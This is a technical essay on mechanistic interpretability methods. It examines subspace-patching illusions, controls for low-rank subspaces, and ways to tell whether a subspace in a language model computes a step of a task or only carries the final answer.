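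Suppose a component's activation is (2, 0) on prompts whose answer is even and (−2, 0) on prompts whose answer is odd. Later layers read only the second coordinate, so the component contributes nothing. The rest of the model contributes +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the sign of the total determines the answer. A researcher now copies part of the activation from an even prompt into an odd one. Along the unit vector $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the patched activation is

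$$h_{\text{odd}} + vv^\top(h_{\text{even}} - h_{\text{odd}}) = (-2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)$$

| Part copied from the even prompt | Activation after the patch | Component's contribution | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 | −1 | Odd |
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 | −1 | Odd |
| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | 0 | −1 | Odd |
| Whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 | −1 | Odd |
| Direction (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | +1 | Even |

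The difference between the prompts comes from the first coordinate, but the patch writes half of that difference into the second, where later layers can read it. The resulting activation, (0, 2), never occurs in a normal run. Someone who tested only the direction (1, 1) would conclude that the component stores whether the answer is even.

Testing the direction by keeping only it, and then by removing it, would not expose the mistake. On an even prompt, keeping only the part along (1, 1) gives (1, 1), for a total of 2 and the right answer. Removing that part gives (1, −1), for a total of 0, which leaves the model at chance. The direction therefore looks both sufficient and necessary. But removing the whole activation does no harm, which reveals the mistake. If removing part of a component does much more damage than removing all of it, the intervention may have created the effect.

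The risk depends on how the researcher finds the direction. DAS optimizes for any direction that produces the desired change, so it can find (1, 1). PCA would pick the first coordinate, and patching that has no effect. ACE would find nothing here, because the product of the activation covariance, diag(4, 0), and the gradient, (0, 1), is zero.

### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They used DAS to find a direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and its second matrix maps them to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the MLP's output.

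For comparison, they ran DAS on the residual stream just after the same layer. Every direction there is visible to at least one later component, so they instead treated a direction as connected if the three main mover heads could read it through their queries. The table shows what percentage of the score gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

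| Part patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Connected part of that direction | 14% | 128% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 14% |

The MLP results match the constructed example. The direction has a large effect, its two parts have much smaller effects on their own, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the right answer. The residual-stream direction behaves as a real signal should, and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive.

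Using more dimensions doesn't prevent the illusion. Makelov and colleagues found that it was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces. They also found it in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction could change the city the model gives for the Eiffel Tower.

Attention heads are less exposed to this problem. $W_O$ maps a head's short averaged value vector to a much wider space, so that vector normally has no disconnected directions at that step. The risk returns if a researcher patches the head output along an arbitrary direction of the residual stream, because part of that direction can lie outside the 64 dimensions the head can write to. The head's output is always zero there, but later layers may still respond to changes. Choosing directions inside the span of $W_O$ prevents this. The principal components Hu and colleagues used for Llama 3 lie in that span automatically.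 Their three heads also pass the comparison with the whole component, since the six-dimensional versions worked almost as well as the full head outputs.

### The reply and the remaining disagreement

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part, because a network's activity can include components that later weights map to zero. A test that penalises disconnected parts could therefore reject correct explanations.

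Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues consider the third coordinate faithful, since it carries the input to the output. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues copy activity from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. Patching the third coordinate raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the connected part raises it only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

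This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, but the connected part has length 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives a hidden activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes it. This doesn't show that the test is reliable, because the toy network's later weights use only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes the rescaled test.

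The reply's criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues would treat 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it closes about half the score gap, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. The factual-recall experiment also weakens the objection, because patching did change the model's answers there.

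The remaining disagreement is partly about interpretation. In the two-coordinate example, one can describe the component as sending no signal, or as active along both (1, 1) and (1, −1), with effects on the output that cancel exactly. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, and a patch along (1, 1) breaks the cancellation. Wu and colleagues regard such hidden structure as a discovery about the network. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a learned pair of cancelling signals.

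One experiment supports Makelov and colleagues' argument. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they could still find a direction in its activations with an even stronger effect than before, although training can't have put a signal there. A successful patch therefore shows that a subspace can control the answer, but we need further evidence, such as the comparison with the whole component, to show that the model normally uses it. Merullo and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their inhibition heads.

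### Algorithms in random weights

Even a real subspace may not be evidence that training shaped the weights around it. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas froze the random internal weights of two-layer transformers, including every $W_O$, and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding. With a width of 1,024, these models reached a median test accuracy of 100% over ten random starts on all four algorithmic tasks.

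| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value by its label | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The frozen models also resemble trained ones internally. On modular addition, their embeddings formed circles, and two measures of the algorithm suggested that they used the rotation method. When the task was to find a value by its label, their attention patterns looked like those of induction heads.

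Zhong and Andreas explain this as subspace selection. A wide random network already computes many different functions on different subspaces, and training the embeddings steers its activity into a subspace where the function is useful. The embeddings and the unembedding usually both have to be trained. On modular addition, training only the unembedding gave 0.4% test accuracy, and training only the embeddings gave 1.2%, both close to the 0.5% expected from guessing.

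A frozen model really does use its low-dimensional subspace to solve the task, so the subspace isn't a false positive. But it isn't evidence that training built an algorithm into $W_O$, because the entries of $W_O$ are random numbers. An SVD of $W_O$ would find only chance structure. A claim about learned weights therefore needs a comparison with a frozen model of the same width. If the trained and frozen models need about the same number of dimensions, the low number comes from the task and the embeddings.

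At width 16, however, training the internal weights raises accuracy on modular addition from 1.3% to 97.2%, so learned internal weights matter when there are few dimensions to choose a subspace from. Language models are much wider than 16, so a small subspace in one of them could reflect learned internal weights, a favourable choice of embeddings, or both.

### Matched-rank controls

The most basic matched-rank control uses a random subspace, which rules out that any subspace of that size would work. In a wide model, nearly any direction related to the task would beat this control, because a random subspace of $r$ dimensions contains on average only $r/d$ of any direction's squared length. In Llama 3.1 8B, Schiffman used 32 and 35 of 4,096 dimensions at his two sites, less than 1% at each. Keeping random subspaces of those sizes gave an AUC of 0.50, and removing them left the AUC at 1.00.

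Principal components are a harder control because they rule out the possibility that the subspace works only because it holds the largest activity. On the name task, they did worse than ACE at both flipping and removal. Flipping the principal components at the last token gave an AUC of 0.15–0.63, compared with 0.00–0.08 for ACE.

Tang and colleagues added a further control in their study of factual relations, such as a country and its capital, in Llama 3 8B. Each prompt contained 12 examples, and the researchers shuffled the answers to make a corrupted version. They patched the residual stream at layer 30 from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, first in the learned subspace and then in its complement, which is everything outside that subspace.

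| Part patched | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The complement has 55 times as many dimensions but restores nothing, so the size of the intervention can't explain the recovery. In Qwen2.5 7B, patching a 45-dimensional subspace raised accuracy from 32.5% to 53.0%, while patching its complement lowered accuracy to 21.0%.

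The complement still contains useful information. In another test, Tang and colleagues took the change in activity that examples cause and added parts of it to a prompt with no examples. Adding the part in the complement gave 39% accuracy when the change came from one example and 58% when it came from twelve. Adding the part in the learned subspace gave 51% and about 66%. They conclude that the subspace carries most, but not all, of the recoverable signal, which fits both tests.

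A third test added noise either inside the subspace or in its complement. With noise about twice as large as the activation, accuracy fell to just over 20% in the first case but stayed at about two-thirds in the second. This comparison is less convincing because the same total amount of noise is 7.4 times as strong per dimension when spread over 73 dimensions as when spread over 4,023. Noise in a random 73-dimensional subspace would be a fairer control.

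### New inputs, tasks and answers

Testing a subspace on held-out inputs shows whether it works only on the prompts used to find it. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when its training data contains few names, so they tested it with new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

To rule out dependence on wording or punctuation, Tang and colleagues wrote the same examples in symbols, as questions and answers, and in ordinary sentences. Activations for the different formats had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 inside the learned subspace, 0.89 in the whole residual stream and 0.79 in the complement. This similarity doesn't show that the model uses the subspace in the same way across formats. Testing that would require patching activations from one format into another and checking the answers.

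One control tests a subspace from another task on the task being studied. Tang and colleagues tried to make the model follow a different relation by patching in activity from prompts about that relation. Patching succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 3.3% with a subspace of the same size from unrelated relations, and 2.3% with a random one. With no patch, the model gave the target answer in 2.5% of cases. The learned subspace therefore does more than carry features that every task of this kind shares.

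The second control removes the subspace and measures performance on other tasks, to rule out general damage to the model. A subspace that supposedly carries an added constant shouldn't be needed to copy a number or complete an ordinary sentence. Subtraction may use the same representation of numbers, though, so worse performance on subtraction wouldn't refute the claim.

Changing the answer labels, so that the same rule requires different output words, rules out a subspace that only promotes particular tokens. For addition, a prompt could ask for number words instead of digits. Schiffman has evidence of this kind for verb agreement. He found the direction using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but changing it also made Llama 3.1 write "artificial intelligence have". Kean and Boix-Adsera used answer-label controls in their study of logical inference.

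In a different test, Tang and colleagues replaced the answers in the examples with random unrelated tokens and compared the activations with those from the original prompt. The cosine similarity was 0.77 in the learned subspace and 0.63 in the whole residual stream. They take this as a sign that the subspace represents the task robustly. But examples with random answers no longer show which relation the model should follow, and the query stayed the same, so the similarity could come from information about the query instead of the task.

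### Replacement values and training runs

Comparing mean ablation with zero ablation shows whether the model failed because it lost information or because it received an unfamiliar value. Suppose a direction holds 10 for even answers and 12 for odd ones, and later layers use 11 as the threshold between them. Mean ablation sets the value to 11, which favors neither answer. Zero ablation sets it to 0, so the model always answers "even". Accuracy on a balanced test is 50% either way, but with zero ablation all the errors are on odd answers. Errors concentrated on one answer can therefore show that the replacement value itself is biasing the model.

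The average can also be a value that doesn't occur in normal runs. For example, if the model represents numbers as points on a circle, their average is the centre, which represents no number. A researcher can avoid this by replacing the subspace's contents with those from a randomly chosen prompt. These contents do occur in normal runs, though they may not fit the rest of the activation. If the model fails under all three interventions, an unusual value in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

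Training several models from different random starting weights rules out the possibility that a subspace is an accident of one training run. The models' subspaces can lie in unrelated directions, so they should be compared by what they do. In the three transformers that Schiffman trained on the same Markov chain, the three-dimensional subspaces overlapped by about 3%, compared with an average of about 5% for random subspaces of that size. Yet a linear map could match one model's coordinates to another's with average correlations of about 0.98.

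Subspaces from different models can correlate highly by chance, so the comparison needs a control. Schiffman trained 12 such models and compared them using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates that correlate most strongly between two models. It gives three correlations for three-dimensional subspaces. The first was 0.89 even for random subspaces, so a high first correlation is little evidence that two models share a subspace. The third was 0.95 for the ACE subspaces of trained models, 0.45 for those of untrained models, and 0.16 for random subspaces.

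Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so researchers compare different models instead. A finding that holds across models has passed a demanding test, because the models differ in data and design as well as in their random starting weights. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 7B lacks the six-dimensional addition pattern found in Llama, but this may be due to its different tokenisation rather than a flaw in the original finding.

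## Telling a subspace that computes from one that only carries the answer

Suppose a language model has to answer "1" or "2". Its final matrix scores each token by taking the dot product of a fixed vector with the last activation $h$, so the difference between the two scores is

$$w_1^\top h - w_2^\top h = (w_1 - w_2)^\top h$$

At this point, keeping only the direction $w_1 - w_2$ preserves every choice between the two answers, and fixing that direction at its average makes the model choose the same answer every time. One dimension is therefore sufficient and necessary whatever the question is about, so the result doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

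Weights, rather than directions, do the computing. They read numbers from some directions and write new ones along others. A subspace takes part in a computation if later weights use its contents as input to a further step of the task's rule. It merely carries the answer if the only remaining step is to turn its contents into an output token. Both kinds of subspace can pass tests that keep only the subspace or remove it.

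### A verdict on four forms of argument

Kean and Boix-Adsera tested logical inference with 10,720 short arguments. Each argument has a rule of the form "if A, then B", a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. In the table, $a$ is +1 if the fact is about A and −1 if about B, and $b$ is +1 if the fact is affirmative and −1 if it is negative.

| Fact | Conclusion | $a$ | $b$ | Verdict |
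|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | B is true | +1 | +1 | Valid |
| A is false | B is false | +1 | −1 | Invalid |
| B is true | A is true | −1 | +1 | Invalid |
| B is false | A is false | −1 | −1 | Valid |

The argument is valid when the product $ab$ is +1. This product is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$, so the model has to combine them nonlinearly. For example, one layer might hold $a$ and $b$ along two directions, and the next might multiply them and write the product along a third. The multiplication would need two dimensions as input, but everything after it would need only one. Because the sufficient rank falls after the multiplication, the layer with the lowest rank may be the one with the least left to compute.

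The rank sufficient for logical inference fell sharply with depth, to two at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and one at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. Removing these subspaces lowered the two models' average accuracy on three sets of unseen arguments from 97–99% to 50–51%, while keeping only these subspaces left it at 96–99%. Removal largely preserved performance on the control tasks and had little effect on predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article. Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models contain specialised machinery for logic, similar to a brain network that Kean and other colleagues described earlier.

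A subspace that only carried the verdict, valid or invalid, would produce the same results. Removing it would hurt performance on logic questions but not on other tasks, which don't need the verdict. It would also work for arguments made of nonsense words, because "valid" means the same thing whatever the argument is about.

The subspace might carry something narrower, the label "1" or "2". To check this, Kean and Boix-Adsera asked the same two-choice factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the logic subspace lowered accuracy to 0% with the number labels and did not affect it with the letters. Guessing would score 50%, so the model may have stopped writing either permitted number. The subspace clearly carries the label at that layer. In Gemma the contrast was weaker, and accuracy fell somewhat in every format.

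Removing the subspace at layer 22 of Qwen also largely spared the questions with number labels, so that subspace isn't the general channel for writing 1 or 2. Subspaces fitted at later layers gradually become one. Keeping two dimensions also began to preserve the model's ability to tell sentences from nonsense at layer 26, and to recall words at layer 30. But the logic prompts always used 1 for valid and 2 for invalid, so the layer-22 subspace could still hold the label rather than the verdict. Removing it while the model answers the same arguments with A and B would test this more directly.

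A plot of Qwen's activations suggests that the two-dimensional subspace at layer 22 carries the verdict. A straight line in this plane separates the valid arguments from the invalid ones. If the plane held only $a$ and $b$, the valid forms would sit at opposite corners of a square and no straight line could separate them from the invalid ones, so the model must already have combined the two facts.

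The case is less clear for Gemma. Its activations form clusters that correspond to the forms of argument, so they may still contain the separate facts. Linear classifiers could decode the logical features almost perfectly only from layer 24, three layers after one dimension was sufficient. One dimension can also hold more than the verdict. For example, the sum $a + b$ is 2 or −2 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones, so a later nonlinear layer could compute the verdict from its absolute value. The projection also applies at every token, so a rank of one leaves one number per token, and later attention heads could still combine facts stored at different tokens.

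The same subspaces did not support a longer kind of deduction. In one control task, the model reads statements about invented categories, such as "All snicks are cumps", and decides whether a named individual belongs to one of them. Removing the subspaces damaged performance, and so did keeping only them. The damage from removal suggests that the two tasks share something, but if the subspaces were general machinery for logic, keeping them should have preserved at least some of this ability.

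They may share a broad judgement that a statement is right. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten Qwen and Gemma models. They found a direction by subtracting the average activation for arguments that a model labelled invalid from the average for those it labelled valid. In Qwen2.5 32B, adding or subtracting this direction flipped nearly every verdict in late layers and almost none in early ones, as one would expect if the model computes the verdict in between.

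They found a second direction in the same way for judging whether a plain statement is true. In Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3-14B, its cosine similarity to the validity direction was roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and each direction could flip the other kind of judgement. Directions for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks were much less similar to the validity direction, with values from −0.17 to 0.13. Qwen2.5 32B's answers also mixed up validity and truth. It classified every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one.

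The models differ from those in the logic-subspace study, so the comparison is indirect. Still, removing the logic subspace damaged performance on the deduction task, where the model judges whether a statement is true, but not on the factual questions, where it chooses between two answers. A useful further control would have the model judge single factual statements, such as "Whales are fish". If removing the subspace damaged performance on that task too, it would be hard to describe the subspace as a mechanism for logic.

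### One axis for singular and plural

Verb agreement raises the same problem in an even simpler form. Schiffman measured how strongly each of his six language models preferred "are" and "were" to "is" and "was" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". The AUC here is the probability that this preference is stronger for a plural subject than for a singular one. The table gives results for the single direction that ACE found in the residual stream at the last token.

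| Model | Layer | Intact | Only axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

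The axis gives precise control over verb number. For "The key next to the cabinets", flipping it lowered the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Across prompts, the coordinates along the axis correlate at 0.92–0.97 between models in the GPT-2 family and at 0.62–0.94 between models from different families.

But the axis comes very late in every model, and in two of them after the last layer. In GPT-2 Large, the map from there to the verb preference is linear, so one dimension must be enough, as in the two-answer example. Schiffman also chose each layer because flipping had the strongest effect there, which favours late layers because fewer components are left to correct the change.

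The hard part of this task is working out which noun is the subject. The axis seems to hold the result, since directions found in early layers had little influence on the verb. Keeping only the axis improved agreement in all six models, so the rest of the activation must push towards the wrong verb on some prompts, probably because it still contains the number of the second noun. Changing the axis also affects "has" and "have", so the axis is best described as carrying grammatical number, which later weights turn into the form of whichever verb comes next.

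### Fitting an operator to the coordinates

A stronger test compares how the coordinates change with a known rule. Let $z_t$ be the coordinates of the activation at token $t$ within the subspace. One can fit a matrix $A$ by least squares so that

$$z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$$

and then compare its eigenvalues with those of the rule. An eigenvalue is a factor $\lambda$ by which the matrix multiplies some vector without changing its direction, so $Av = \lambda v$. If another network uses different coordinates $z' = Bz$, its matrix is $BAB^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The comparison therefore works without knowing what each direction stands for.

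Schiffman tried this on his four-state Markov chain. At each step, the chain stays where it is with probability 0.75 or moves on to the next state with probability 0.25, and state 4 leads back to state 1. Row $i$ of the transition matrix gives the probabilities after state $i$:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

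Its eigenvalues are $1$, $0.75 + 0.25i$, $0.75 - 0.25i$ and $0.5$. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the long-run distribution, which gives each state a probability of 25% and does not change with another step. Any other distribution is this one plus a deviation whose four entries sum to zero. Three of the entries determine the fourth, so the deviations form a three-dimensional space, and the other three eigenvalues describe how they change.

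The eigenvalue 0.5 belongs to the deviation (1, −1, 1, −1), which halves at each step. The complex pair corresponds to a plane in which deviations rotate by about 18 degrees and shrink by about 21% per step. Subtracting the average activation removes the constant part, leaving only these three eigenvalues to compare.

He trained the three networks on 3,000 sequences of 32 states, and their weights ended up almost unrelated. All three predicted the next state with 74.8% accuracy, close to the best possible 75%. Keeping only the three dimensions that ACE selected left accuracy unchanged, and removing them lowered it to 24–26%, about the 25% expected by chance.

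The three subspaces barely overlap, with principal angles between 76 and 89 degrees, but they hold almost the same information. For each pair of networks, the first two canonical correlations were 0.999 and the third was 0.93–0.96. The fitted eigenvalues also matched the chain:

| | Complex pair | Real eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.50 |
| Network 1 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.51 |
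| Network 2 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.49 |
| Network 3 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.48 |

Because the chain is random, even a perfect predictor explains only half the variance in the next state. The fitted matrices reached more than 98% of that limit.

The matching eigenvalues are weaker evidence than they seem for Schiffman's conclusion that the networks represent the chain's dynamics internally. Suppose a network only recorded the current state, using a separate point for each of the four states, with the points not all in one plane. After state 1, the average of the next coordinates is 0.75 times the point for state 1 plus 0.25 times the point for state 2, and similarly for the other states. For any such points, a linear map can reproduce these four averages, and it always has the chain's three eigenvalues. The fit would succeed even if the network had learned nothing about the transitions, because they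 come from the sequences the researcher feeds in.

The network also never applies the matrix $A$, because it has only one layer and attention at one token can't read the finished activation of another. Accuracy doesn't test the transition rule either, because predicting that the current state will repeat is right 75% of the time. The experiment does show that three dimensions record the current state and that the network's predictions depend on this record. The record has little noise, since noise would have shrunk the fitted eigenvalues. Keeping only those dimensions and checking whether the network still gives the next state a probability of 25% would test whether it uses the record to apply the rule.

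Fitting an operator is more informative when a subspace has too few dimensions to give every state an independent direction. In the modular addition networks, about 15 dimensions represented 53 answers. For 53 arbitrary points in 15 dimensions, there is usually no linear map that takes each point to the next. A good fit therefore shows that the points are arranged regularly, as in the rotations that appeared when those networks began to generalise. The linear map between two sites in the name task is even better evidence, because it predicted the effect of an intervention that was not used in the fit.

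### Checking the intermediate steps

If a model follows a rule in stages, one can look for the values that the rule produces along the way. Finding them isn't enough, as Darade and Thorat (2026) showed in *Represented Is Not Computed*. They trained transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from zero on the right, is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

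For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient $N/B^D$ is 15.94, which rounds down to the answer, 15. The trained models got 99.83% of unseen questions right. A linear readout could recover the quotient from the residual stream at the token for $D$, explaining 96% of its variance. Much of this information was also readable in untrained networks.

Darade and Thorat then replaced the keys and values that the attention heads at the answer tokens read from that token with those from another prompt. When the other prompt had a different $N$ or $B$, the answer never changed, though it should have if the heads were reading the quotient. When the other prompt differed only in $D$, the model gave that prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The heads therefore read from this token only which digit to report.

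The test covers one route, so the models could compute the quotient elsewhere. But in a reduced set of attention routes that preserved 93.4% accuracy, information about $N$, $B$ and $D$ stayed mostly separate until it reached the answer tokens.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model doesn't use information that it does use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing directions in the residual stream that encode nesting depth had little effect, but interventions on queries and keys showed that attention uses this kind of information to select positions. A model's written reasoning can also contain the value. Dalton, whose swaps of a carry subspace rarely had the predicted effect, also tested checkpoints from two training stages of a model on ten problems. Both solved all ten, but when given written reasoning that ended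 in a wrong answer, one repeated that answer on all ten and the other on seven.

### Edits with a predictable wrong answer

Changing an intermediate value should cause a specific error that depends on what the model does next, whereas changing a stored answer has the same effect whatever step follows. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task around this difference in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained 7-billion-parameter language models to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Part of each state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves.

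The researchers changed this bit in the residual stream, at the token where it had just appeared, without changing the text. If the model uses the stored bit, it should apply the next move to the changed state. A Qwen model did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. The same edit in random directions produced the predicted result in about 2% of cases. The edit used 16 dimensions, but one was enough for the full effect in the first version and two in the second.

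Two further checks showed that the edit did not simply insert an answer. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. They also copied in an activation from a real prompt where the same state had led to a different next bit. In the first version of the task, the model's output then matched the current move in 80% of cases and the copied prompt's continuation in 20%.

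Producing the right error once would have been weaker evidence, because an ordinary steering vector can do this while acting mostly outside the 16-dimensional subspace. In the first version, a steering vector built from average head outputs led to the target state in 64.3% of unseen cases, although at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace.

The addition experiment in Llama 3 tests this by adding the same average head outputs to prompts with different query numbers. If the vector for the constant 5 turns both 31 into 36 and 40 into 45, it can't contain the finished answer. This usually worked even with six dimensions per head, so those dimensions carry a number that later layers still have to add.

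### From the input to the coordinates

The most complete evidence shows how the attention heads produce the coordinates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. Each token gives only partial information about the current state, so the network has to combine evidence from many tokens. The three states' probabilities add up to 1, so two coordinates are enough to describe them.

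At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. Its transition matrix has eigenvalue 1 once and eigenvalue $1 - 3x$ twice. Evidence from a token $n$ steps back should therefore count in proportion to $(1-3x)^n$. With $x = 0.15$, each step back multiplies its weight by 0.55.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this decay in the head's attention weights. The OV matrix mapped the three symbols to vectors pointing to the corners of a triangle, as their equations predict. The head's output is the weighted sum of these vectors, so every coordinate can be traced to particular tokens. The eigenvalue appears in the network's attention pattern, and a fit to successive activations can't show that.

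The theory also predicts when a single head will fail. If $x$ is greater than one third, the eigenvalue is negative, so a token's evidence should alternate between counting for and against a state from one step to the next. One head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative. One-head networks did perform worse in this case. In two-head networks, the heads wrote in opposite directions, and their attention patterns together produced the alternating signs.

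The heads add up the evidence from each token separately, but correct probabilities require combining it nonlinearly, so the MLP corrects the heads' output. Piotrowski and colleagues could describe the result of this correction but not fully explain how the MLP produces it. Their equations for the heads also fit less well when the symbols reveal the hidden state very clearly.
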